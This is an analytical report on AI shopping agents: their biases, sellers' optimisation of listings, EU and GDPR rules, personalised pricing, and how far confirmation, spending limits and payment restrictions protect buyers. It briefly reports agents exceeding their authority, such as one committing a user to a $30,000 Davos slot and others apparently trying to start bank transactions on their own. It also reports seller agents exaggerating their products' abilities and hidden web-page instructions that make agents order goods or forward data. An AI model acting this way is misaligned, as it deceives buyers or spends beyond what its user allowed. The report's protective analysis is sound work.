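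If all eight products were identical and position didn't matter, each would get 12.5% of the orders. The study's estimates imply something quite different.

| Position of an identical product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, far left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second from left | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third from left | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, far right | 5% | 4% | 12% |

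For example, an agent might be choosing between two pairs of black running shoes in size 42 that differ only in price. Pair A costs €99 and is at the bottom right. Pair B costs €119 and is in the top row, second from the left.

The study gives every product a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to B's score and the second column adds 0.557, while the higher price subtracts 1.623 × ln(119/99), or about 0.299. B therefore leads by 1.482. Since e^1.482 is about 4.4, the agent buys B about 4.4 times as often as A, so the more expensive pair gets 81% of the orders that go to either one.

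If the shop swaps the two positions, 89% of purchases go to A, and the buyer usually pays €20 less even though the shoes haven't changed. Both prices are within the €120 limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the cheaper pair 69% of the time even in the first layout, because it tends to avoid the second column. The experiment didn't include shoes, so these figures only illustrate how strong the effect can be.

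Labels also affected the agents' choices. A "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop's operator awards, raised it to between 20% and 43%. A platform that wants to influence other companies' agents may therefore do better with its own recommendation than with a labelled ad.

Telling the agent to ignore position hardly reduced the position effect, which also appeared when agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. Such an update could suddenly change a seller's share of orders even if its offer stayed the same.

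### Do newer models have the same habits?

The three models in that study date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones. Other experiments suggest that a preference for the top of the page isn't universal. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that most models had little position bias, and that people had more.

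Microsoft's agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a shoe shop would gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price. The result also comes from older models and applies to agents that negotiate with sellers, which today's consumer products hardly do.

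The best recent evidence is about how the shop, rather than an offer's position in a list, affects an agent's choice. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents searched the web themselves. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

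Every model still preferred some sources. All twelve favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another large general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. The researchers then compared pairs of offers in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, looking at cases where the agent chose only one. When the worse offer came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent chose the worse offer a median of 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

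A preference for well-known shops could protect buyers from fake ones, and an agent may reasonably expect a large retailer to handle returns properly. But these reasons poorly explain a preference between Booking.com and Expedia, which are both established companies. In another test, the researchers kept an offer's title and content but changed the name of its source, and the agents chose it more often under a favoured name. The preference was weaker when the researchers supplied missing information or warned the model against making assumptions about the source.

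Model improvements alone may not solve the problem, since newer versions in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. But the study mostly used smaller or cheaper models, so the strongest agents may behave differently.

### Listings written for agents

Sellers can change how often an agent picks a product by describing the same product differently, without using hidden instructions. The trade calls this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Google encourages a version of it by letting retailers add "conversational attributes" that match the way people phrase questions to an AI.

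Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product description per category and told it not to invent features. Across 200 purchases before and after the rewrite, the product's share of orders rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the cases showed no significant change, but the rest included very large gains, such as 23.6 points for a phone case with Gemini.

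Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such influence in money. They showed an agent two matched products, added one sentence to the first and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The resulting price difference is what the sentence is worth to the seller. The main study ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, mostly with older models.

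| Sentence added to a headphone listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% |

If the headphone results carry over to shoes, a seller could charge about €118 for a €105 pair advertised as having 10,000 customers before GPT-4o stopped preferring it. Claude Sonnet would switch at about €107. This preference may be partly sensible, since a product with many buyers could well be better, and a seller who invents the number is already breaking the law on misleading advertising. The relevance of an endorsement also mattered, as one from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

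An agent may also have to deal with sellers' AI. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents sold software tools to other AI agents. The sellers' only instruction was to compete, yet they exaggerated what their tools could do. With one model, they exaggerated so much that the buyers chose by list position instead. Software tools aren't consumer goods, but a shopping agent has the same problem when it finds ten shoes all described as the best.

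A rewritten page that does well in a simulation may get lost among millions of others on the real web. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tests this by publishing rewritten pages for invented products in 80 categories and having ChatGPT and Gemini rank them. Until tests like this cover ordinary products, the gains from simulated shops are better treated as possible than as typical.

### Can agents still find a better deal?

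People who look at only the first five results don't make ideal choices either. An agent can read hundreds of listings, and the models in the first experiment made almost no mistakes when the buyer named a budget, colour or brand. Price also affected the models' choices about as much as it affects human shoppers' choices.

In the Microsoft simulation, when given the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome for customers. The agents asked about prices and extras that weren't in the listings, which few people would bother to do when ordering a meal.

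When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, though, the value to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. Searching widely therefore helps only if the agent also compares what it finds.

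*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant has no reason to protect one merchant's revenue, so it can show alternatives or tell customers that nothing meets their requirements. Merchants who want a salesperson should use a separate agent with an openly commercial role. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company is testing something similar with Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad. The argument for general assistants is persuasive as long as the provider doesn't depend on the same merchants for its income.

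People still seem to compare products after getting advice from an assistant. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their visits to twenty large retailers. On days when they viewed products at the shop the assistant had named, they looked at a recommended product 44% of the time, compared with 1.5% for products recommended in a similar answer to someone else. But they were also more likely than on other visits to look at two or more products. A buyer who has authorised automatic purchases doesn't make that comparison.

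### Do EU rules reach an agent that shows only one offer?

EU law already restricts hidden advertising and paid ranking, but lawmakers mostly had lists of search results in mind. Four sets of rules matter here:

- **Paid ranking.** The directive on unfair commercial practices bans search results that don't clearly disclose ads or payments for a higher position. Germany has adopted the ban in its Act against Unfair Competition (UWG).
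- **Ranking criteria.** Under the same directive, a service that lets consumers search the offers of different sellers must explain the main criteria for its ranking and their relative importance. Search engines are exempt because they have a similar duty under a separate regulation.
- **Platforms.** The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads, name the advertiser and explain in their terms how their recommender systems work.
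- **Gatekeepers.** The Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids designated large companies to rank their own services above similar ones from competitors.

An agent that names a single pair of shoes has still ranked it above the alternatives. The DMA's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants and applies even if a service presents only one result. The unfair practices directive is less explicit, but it defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the company uses. If a provider took money to name one pair and didn't disclose it, a court would have little reason to treat that more leniently than a paid first place in a list.

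The Digital Services Act has a different gap. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public. Amazon's marketplace clearly qualifies, and so would a shopping assistant built into it. It's less certain that a chatbot qualifies when it writes its own answer from many sources.

These rules are harder to apply to an agent that buys without showing anything, because there is no search result for the provider to label. The best remaining argument is the general ban on hiding a commercial purpose, which applies if the concealment could lead consumers to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such decisions broadly, to include the decision to enter a shop (*Trento Sviluppo*, C-281/12). Switching on a supposedly neutral buying agent could count as well. The provider could also still explain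 the ranking criteria on its website before the buyer activates the agent.

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would address this case more directly through its duty to disclose conflicts of interest and ask for confirmation. Disclosure alone may not achieve much, judging by the readers who chose sponsored books despite the labels. Labels might work better on software, since the agents in the mock shop slightly penalized sponsored products without being asked. A label that an independent agent can read could therefore be more useful than one written for its user.

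### The fine against Google

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Of this, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The Commission found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently than competitors'. The other €430 million was for preventing app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside the Play Store. The fine was Google's first under the DMA, according to Stanciuc's *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026).

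The Commission gave Google 60 days, until 21 September, to end both practices. After that, it can impose a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance.

Constantin writes that Google responded by making search worse, though this is a journalist's judgment and not the company's description. Google had argued in March 2025, when the Commission published its preliminary findings, that further changes to its results would make it harder for people to find what they were looking for and would send less traffic to European businesses. The argument has some merit, since a buyer may well prefer a price and a picture to a link to another comparison site. But Google also profits when the buyer stays, so its view of what is convenient isn't impartial.

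The decision concerns search results and doesn't settle whether Universal Cart would be lawful in the EU. Google could argue that the cart favours nobody, because the merchants remain the sellers and many can take part. A price comparison site would reply that it competes with the cart itself, and that Google has put its own version inside the search engine. If Gemini recommends one pair of shoes and offers to place it in the cart, the competing site doesn't appear at all, even further down the page.

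## What data does an agent need, and can it be used to raise prices?

To order running shoes, an agent needs a size, a price limit, a delivery address and a way to pay. Amazon's and Google's products use much more, including past purchases and conversations. EU law allows much of this if the buyer agrees, but it restricts combining data from different services and reusing it for new purposes. The same data can help a seller estimate how much a buyer would pay. In experiments, agents revealed this kind of information, but there is no well-documented case of a shop using it to charge an agent's user more.

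### What the agent knows and who receives it

| Data | What the agent does with it | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Past purchases and browsing | Finds the right size, reorders goods | Provider |
| Conversations | Works out what the buyer wants | Provider |
| Family, pets, interests, dietary needs | Suggests gifts, rules out products | Provider |
| Payment cards | Pays, picks the card with the best benefits | Provider or wallet, payment companies |
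| Loyalty memberships | Applies points and member prices | Provider, shop |
| Name and delivery address | Completes the order | Provider, shop, delivery company |
| Email and calendar, if the buyer allows it | Finds receipts and dates | Provider |

Amazon openly says that what customers tell Alexa on an Echo speaker shapes their shopping, and that their conversations, browsing and purchases in the shop feed back into Alexa. In one of the company's examples, a customer types a dishwasher's error code into the shopping app, and Alexa identifies the machine as a Bosch because the customer once asked an Echo Show about detergent pods. In another, Alexa has stored a nephew's birthday and suggests presents for when he turns five on 29 July, though he never agreed to this use of his data.

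Google's cart takes account of loyalty points and card benefits, so Google needs to know which cards and memberships a buyer holds. Google Wallet, the company's app for cards and passes, can store both. The cart also affects who can see that a buyer has hesitated. In an ordinary online shop, the retailer sees that someone has left shoes in the basket and can show them advertisements later. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) reports that the new cart changes where this data is held and how advertisers can reach people who abandon a purchase. Google can see that a buyer saved a pair from each of three shops and bought none of them, while each shop can see at most what happened to its own pair.

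An independent shop may learn less about a customer who sends an agent than about one who spends half an hour on its website. dpa's warning that retailers could build psychological profiles of customers applies most directly to Amazon, which both sells the goods and provides the agent. For other shops, the risk depends on what the agent's provider passes on to them.

### Does this fit with the GDPR?

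The GDPR binds an agent's provider and the shop, but not people who use the agent for their own household shopping. National authorities were only starting to issue advice on agents in February 2026, according to *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė's column for an association of privacy professionals. Michael Will, president of BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority for the private sector, said that agents can make everyday life easier but carry considerable risks (BayLDA, 2025). LfDI MV, the authority in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, has since published a guide for small public bodies and businesses, *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026).

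*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), goes into more detail. It is also written for organisations and expressly excludes private use, but much of its reasoning applies to a company that runs a shopping agent. It supports dpa's view that agents are harder to reconcile with some GDPR principles than with others.

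**Data minimisation** is less of an obstacle to shopping agents than it looks. An agent needs some context, and one that knows the buyer returned a size 43 last year is less likely to order that size again. But it needs only that fact, not ten years of orders. AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on a guest list, where a person or an agent can ask the organiser instead of downloading every name. The authority also recommends separate memories for separate tasks, strict retention periods and a way to switch storage off.

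The AEPD says an agent can sometimes reduce the amount of data collected, because a person who no longer visits websites leaves no cookie trail there. The shopper benefits only if the agent's provider doesn't collect the same data itself. The AEPD also warns against both rejecting agents irrationally and accepting them uncritically.

**Purpose limitation** causes more trouble, although it lets a company reuse data for a compatible purpose. A customer who asks a kitchen speaker about detergent pods probably expects only an answer to that question. Few people would object if the company also used the conversation to help with a broken dishwasher, because that purpose is closely related. Estimating the household's income from the conversation would be a different purpose, and a phrase as vague as "to improve your shopping experience" would hardly cover it.

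Some of the data also has special protection. Dietary needs can reveal an illness or a religion. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a case about a pharmacist who sold through Amazon, that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if no prescription is needed. A provider whose agent orders such products will usually need the buyer's explicit consent.

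Transparency is difficult when an agent searches the whole web, because the provider can't tell in advance which shop will get the buyer's address. AEPD expects companies to tell people about additional recipients, storage periods and new purposes. A provider can describe the types of recipient beforehand and record the actual shops in a log. The Court of Justice has held that a company must generally name the actual recipients if a buyer asks afterwards. Amazon lets customers ask Alexa for Shopping what information it has about them and change the details. This is useful, but a list of pets and hobbies doesn't show what the company has inferred from them.

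Some data can be shared without **consent**. The provider may pass on an address, for example, because it can't deliver the shoes otherwise. The rule is stricter when Amazon and Google link their services. The DMA forbids designated companies from combining personal data from, say, a marketplace or search engine with data from their other services unless the user specifically consents. They can't avoid this by arguing that the agent works better with the data. If Amazon brought the two-way exchange with Alexa to Germany, it would have to offer customers a real choice, including a less personalised version for those who refuse. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the Commission produced joint guidelines on how the DMA fits with the GDPR. The Board has announced another set on the AI Act for 2026.

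**The rule on solely automated decisions**, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An order has a legal effect because it creates a contract. But the buyer asked for it, and the article allows such decisions with explicit consent or where a contract requires them, as long as the person can ask for a human to step in. It is harder to apply the rule to a price that software sets for one buyer. Under the older EU guidelines that AEPD relies on, a price difference is significant if it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out, which an extra €10 for running shoes won't do.

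On the whole, dpa is right about purpose limitation and about data that moves between services, but it is too pessimistic about data minimisation, which depends on how the provider builds the agent.

### When is a price personalised?

People use "personalised pricing" for several practices that affect a buyer quite differently. Suppose a pair of running shoes normally costs €95.

| Practice | Example |
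|---|---|
| Personalised price | Two people look at the same pair at the same time. One sees €95 and the other €115, because of data about them. |
| Upselling | Both can have the pair for €95, but the shop shows one of them a €119 model as well. |
| Price change over time | Everyone sees €95 on Monday and €105 on Friday. |
| Random price test | Two people see different prices, but a lottery decides who sees which. |

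Since May 2022, EU law has required online shops to tell consumers before the purchase if they have personalised a price by automated means. The duty doesn't cover prices that merely follow demand or the time of day, and it doesn't apply to flights and train tickets. The shop also doesn't have to say which data it used or what other people pay. If an agent places the order, the notice may reach only the agent. A good agent could respond by checking another shop or asking the buyer, but a poor one would ignore it. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

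There is some evidence that prices differ between people, but much less that shops use personal data to set them. In 2018 the European Commission published a study of 160 online shops in eight countries. It compared what shoppers with different profiles saw. Prices for identical products differed in 6% of the comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%.

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative reported a larger gap in the United States. They had more than 400 volunteers check grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that didn't use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The volunteers' results are consistent with that explanation, so they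 show that a platform can easily charge people different prices but don't establish that it profiles them.

Dubé and Misra (2023) used price experiments at an American recruitment website, whose customers were employers, to estimate the effects of fully personalised prices. Personalised prices would have raised the company's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would have been 23% worse off by their measure, but more than 60% of them would have paid less. Shops that know their customers' limits can also sell to people who would otherwise not buy, so a student with €80 might get the shoes after all.

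### The dispute over Google's "upselling"

Google announced UCP on 11 January 2026. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, soon accused the company of planning "personalized upselling", which she described as analysing people's chats to overcharge them. Her post had nearly 400,000 views by 14 January, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, repeated the accusation.

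Owens could point to UCP's public roadmap, which, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google*, listed modules for cross-selling and upselling, with recommendations "based on user context". A technical article from Google also included "dynamic pricing" among the things AI shopping has to support. Neither phrase refers to higher prices for the same product, and dynamic pricing normally means that prices change over time.

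Google replied with four points:

- Merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites.
- Upselling means showing people more expensive products that might interest them.
- Direct Offers, its pilot for special deals, can lower a price or add free delivery but can't raise a price.
- Its Business Agent can't change a retailer's prices on the basis of an individual's data.

The reply answers the accusation as Owens made it, since the upselling module would suggest a different product. It is less reassuring about discounts. Suppose a shop raises the price of the €95 shoes to €115 on its own site and on Google, then offers €20 off to people who seem likely to walk away. The shop has kept to Google's price rule, and every offer is a reduction. But buyers whom the software doesn't identify as hesitant pay €20 more than before.

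Warren pursued the issue in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published on 4 February (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She asked which user data would determine the products and prices people see, which Google services it came from, and how retailers would decide who gets special discounts and loyalty rewards. These questions are better than the original accusation because they also cover discounts. The letter also refers to UCP's function for linking a buyer's identity to a retailer. This link can get a loyal customer the member price, and it also lets the retailer identify the buyer.

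### What is a €120 limit worth to a seller?

The buyer in the running example will pay up to €120. If the shoes normally cost €95, the buyer keeps €25 that they were willing to spend. A seller who knew the limit could charge €120 and still make the sale, so the buyer could lose up to €25. If the shop paid €60 for the shoes, its margin would rise from €35 to €60.

The buyer loses this money only if the agent fails to check other shops. If another shop sells the same pair for €95, a seller who asks €120 loses the order. The risk is greater when only one shop carries the product or when the agent stops at the first offer below the limit. The instruction "at most €120" can itself cause the problem if the agent treats €120 as an acceptable price rather than a maximum.

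AP2 doesn't normally reveal the spending limit to the shop, because the payment mandate that contains it goes elsewhere. The shop also signs its order, including the price, before it receives any mandate, so the limit can't influence that first price. This protection is weaker if a large retailer processes its own payments, because it could then see the limit and remember it for the next order.

UCP is compatible with AP2, as *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) explains. But keeping the buyer's spending limit out of the payment data doesn't help if the agent reveals it earlier, for example by asking a shop's system for "running shoes up to €120". Buyers do have a legal reason to want the shop to know the limit, since a shop that has seen it can hardly enforce an order that exceeds it. They would be safest if the shop learned the limit only after committing to a price.

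### Can a seller guess the limit from the conversation?

An agent that bargains with a seller's software can reveal the buyer's spending limit without stating it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with wireless headphones. One AI model played the buyer's agent and another played the seller, who had five pairs in stock at prices from $49.99 to $399.99. They talked for up to four rounds. A third AI then read the conversation, without seeing the price list, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

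Half of the buyers' agents received a description of a person but no budget. One was shopping for a graduate student on a very tight budget, another for an audiophile with an expensive system at home. The researchers had set a spending limit for each person but didn't tell the agent. The other half received only a budget in dollars and strict orders to keep it secret. Each row below covers 60 conversations with each kind of agent.

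| Buyer's limit | Average estimate, agent had a description | Average estimate, agent had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimate rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the buyer's limit when the agent had a description of the buyer, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. The agents with a description shopped as the person described would, which broke no instruction. The student's agent, for example, asked several questions about whether a better pair was worth another $40.

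The two researchers then had an AI remove every reference to the buyers' jobs, hobbies and finances from the conversations. The estimates still rose by $93 per $100, because the buyers' questions and reactions to prices were still revealing. When the descriptions contained no words about money, the figure fell to $85.

These results need some caution because a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part and may have been unusually good at interpreting its own text. The researchers, not real shoppers, set the limits. The third AI also needed the prices in the conversation to find the right scale. Without them, it put the audiophile's limit at $1,390. Above all, the seller never used an estimate to charge anyone more. It worked from a fixed price list and could only give discounts of up to 10%.

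The accuracy matters for the shoe buyer too. Near the €120 limit, the estimates were off by an average of $16 for the $100 buyer and $29 for the $150 buyer. Suppose a shoe seller estimates €120 but knows the true limit could be anywhere between €90 and €150, an average error of €15. At the normal price of €95, it would make the sale about 92% of the time and earn €35 per sale, or roughly €32 per attempt. Its best price would be €105, at which it would make the sale 75% of the time and earn €45, or just under €34 per attempt. The seller gains less than €2 per attempt on average, and the buyer with the €120 limit pays €10 more. An estimate this inaccurate is therefore worth much less to the seller than the full €25, though a shop with millions of orders might still want it.

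In an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), nine models bargained with each other over 50 products for up to 30 rounds, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Alavi and Nozari summarise this line of research as showing large differences between models, some overspending and some unreasonable deals. So a buyer with a weak agent can overpay even if the seller knows nothing about them.

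Alavi and Nozari conclude that better instructions can't stop the leak and propose changing how agents work. A go-between could turn the personal description into a neutral query, the agent could vary the persona it presents, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. Each of these would reduce personalisation. The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion about instructions, because agents that received a figure and no life story gave away far less, and the two groups differed only in what the buyer had told them.

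## How far do the recommended precautions protect buyers?

The three rules from c't protect a buyer's money fairly well, but they do little to protect the buyer's personal data or choice of products. Manual confirmation can catch a wrong size or a second pair of shoes. Spending limits cap the loss, and an agent without access to the bank account can't touch the rest of the buyer's savings. But all three rules apply at payment, when the agent has already chosen which offer to present and its provider already has the buyer's data.

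### Confirming every purchase by hand

A buyer who must approve each order can reject the size 43 order (case A) or the second pair (case B) before paying. Confirmation also stops an order triggered by hidden text on a web page, if the buyer notices that they never asked for the product. It works less well against a convincing fake shop (case C).

According to Pforzheimer Zeitung, the consumer protection ministry in Baden-Württemberg warns that hidden instructions could also make an agent forward data or send messages. A buyer who confirms only purchases has no chance to refuse these actions, which can cause harm even if nothing is bought.

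The rule also depends on people reading what they approve, and evidence from other kinds of software suggests that most people don't. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 smartphone users and a laboratory study of 25 more. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

More recent figures come from AI agents that write software. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those requests were probably fine, but someone who approves nearly all of them can easily stop reading them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted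 it more often, so they had partly switched from approving each step to watching the work. A shopper can't watch and interrupt a purchase that takes seconds. But shoppers are spending their own money, so they may look more closely at requests than programmers do.

What the screen shows therefore matters a good deal. For the running shoes, it would need at least:

- **The seller:** the company's legal name, postal address and web address, not just a logo.
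- **The item:** model, colour, size and quantity, with anything that differs from the buyer's request highlighted.
- **The total price:** including delivery, which can push a €119 pair over the €120 limit.
- **The return terms:** whether the buyer can send the item back, by when, and who pays the postage. For a hotel room the screen should say "no refund" just as prominently.

These details should come from the shop's order, because a manipulated agent that writes its own summary can describe one order and place another.

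Most buyers would probably lose little convenience by confirming purchases themselves. AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 online shoppers by PayPal and the e-commerce company Commerce. Of these, 63% were interested in trying a shopping agent, but only 4% wanted AI help at the checkout. One in five already used AI tools when shopping, and 53% of those said they spent less time searching for products, a saving that buyers keep when they confirm by hand.

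Gibson (2026), in *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf*, reports similar reluctance. In research by Signicat, 65% of consumers welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI buy for them. Signicat sells digital identity services and benefits from such worries, whereas PayPal and Commerce would gain if people bought more through agents. The agreement between the two surveys is more convincing because these companies have different interests.

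Having to approve each purchase is a bigger drawback when the purchase depends on catching a price drop or is made repeatedly. Someone who lets an agent restock household supplies might get 40 approval requests a month, and will probably read the fortieth less carefully than the first.

### Spending limits

A spending limit is most useful when nobody is checking the agent's purchases, but it controls only the amount spent. A €120 limit doesn't prevent the agent from ordering the wrong size, such as a 43, or buying from a fake shop if the purchase costs €120 or less.

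The protection a spending limit gives also depends on the period and the sellers it covers. Suppose a manipulated agent places 40 orders of €25 in one month, or €1,000 in total. The table shows how much of that total each limit would allow.

| Limit | All orders at one shop | Four orders at each of ten shops |
|---|---|---|
| €120 per purchase | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| €120 per merchant per month | €100 | €1,000 |
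| €200 per month in total | €200 | €200 |

The per-purchase limit stops none of these orders because each is far below €120. The merchant limit works well against a single shop that keeps charging, but a fraudster can get around it by opening ten shops. Only the monthly limit works in both cases. It also stops the second order if the agent buys the two pairs of shoes separately.

If a monthly limit resets on the first, an agent can spend €200 on 31 December and another €200 on 1 January. A limit that counts the previous 30 days avoids this. A €15 monthly subscription can also stay below all three limits and still cost €180 a year.

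Buyers would do best to combine the limits. A per-purchase limit stops one large mistake, a monthly limit stops many small ones, and a merchant limit can be set to zero for shops the buyer hasn't approved, which is the best protection of the three against fake shops. But each limit also blocks some purchases the buyer wants. For example, if a household normally spends €180 a month through the agent and sets a €200 monthly limit, the agent can't also buy a €60 coat in a sale.

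Spending limits also protect buyers better when a bank or wallet enforces them. An agent may misread or forget a chat instruction such as "don't spend more than €200 this month", but a bank or wallet can refuse the payment whatever the agent does.

Even that kind of limit only stops payments, so an agent can still promise to pay. CBS News reported that Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A low card limit might have blocked the payment, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from accepting the offer.

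This problem can arise in everyday shopping in Germany, where many shops let customers buy on invoice and pay after delivery. An agent with that option can order €500 of goods without using the card. The spending limit therefore has to cover orders as well as payments, or the buyer has to rule out invoices.

### Keeping the agent out of the bank account

dpa's guidance rejects full access to a bank account but doesn't say what to use instead. Suppose a buyer has €4,000 in a current account and a credit card with a €2,000 limit.

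| Access | Most the agent or an attacker could spend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full login to the current account | €4,000, plus any overdraft | Also reveals salary, rent and every other payment |
| Stored credit card | €2,000 | Anyone who steals the full card details can use them elsewhere |
| Separate card or account holding €150 | €150 | The buyer has to top it up |

A full login gives an agent far more access than it needs to buy shoes, and sharing the password can also weaken the buyer's claim to a refund. Some banks no longer let customers decide whether to give agents access. WinFuture's *Erste Banken sperren KI-Agenten wegen versuchter Transaktionen* (2026) reports that several large US banks are blocking AI agents because some agents had apparently tried to start transactions on their own.

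**A stored card** limits losses to the card's credit line and usually gives the buyer access to chargebacks. But TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert* describes a common setup in which the user saves the full card number, expiry date, security code and addresses with the AI platform. A thief who copied those details could use them to shop almost anywhere. A single-purchase payment token would prevent this.

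**A separate card or account** limits losses the most. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter of Nametag recommends a dedicated current account with a limited balance and real-time alerts. This limit works only if the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically from the main account. Otherwise, purchases can far exceed a €150 balance.

The account has another disadvantage for Americans. It normally comes with a debit card, and federal law protects credit card users better if a fake shop sends nothing. If the bank offers a separate credit card with a low limit, that would both cap losses and give buyers the stronger protection.

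The buyer should also make sure the agent can't use other payment methods. A card with €150 on it gives little protection if the agent can choose a different one. According to the Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), a highly autonomous agent chooses the means, timing and route of payment itself, and can pay within its mandate without asking a person again. The Bundesbank adds that such payments still have a small market share.

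### What other consumer bodies advise

Most consumer bodies' advice concentrates on the seller, which the three German rules don't cover. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg tells online shoppers to look for a name and address in the site's legal notice, and not to accept just a PO box. A foreign address can make complaints harder. The centre also recommends scrolling to the bottom of the page to look for hidden costs and checking for boxes that are already ticked. These checks are meant for people who visit the shop themselves, so someone who uses an agent can apply them only if the agent shows them the seller before paying.

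The German federation vzbv is still looking into agents, and wrote in a procurement notice that they could in future prepare, negotiate or conclude contracts for consumers.

A market snapshot from Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, notes advances in AI agents and calls for continued monitoring because they could harm consumers and competition. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre gave more practical advice in 2023, when it told shoppers to look for independent reviews and to contact the retailer using details they had found themselves. The second step is a good test for case C because a fake shop can print any phone number on its own page but can't easily change the real shop's number in a directory.

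In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes, writing for the British consumer organisation Which?, recommends paying by credit card, researching the retailer, checking its returns policy and being wary of a sudden flood of five-star reviews. She also advises shoppers, if possible, to check out as guests and not save their card details with the retailer. That last tip is hard to follow with an agent that depends on saved details, though a provider could store the card in a wallet without giving the retailer the details.

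In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act protects credit card purchases of items costing between £100 and £30,000 if something goes wrong. Downes says it is unclear whether this protection applies to purchases made within an AI platform. Even if it does, a buyer who sets an agent's spending limit at £80 per purchase would never qualify for it.

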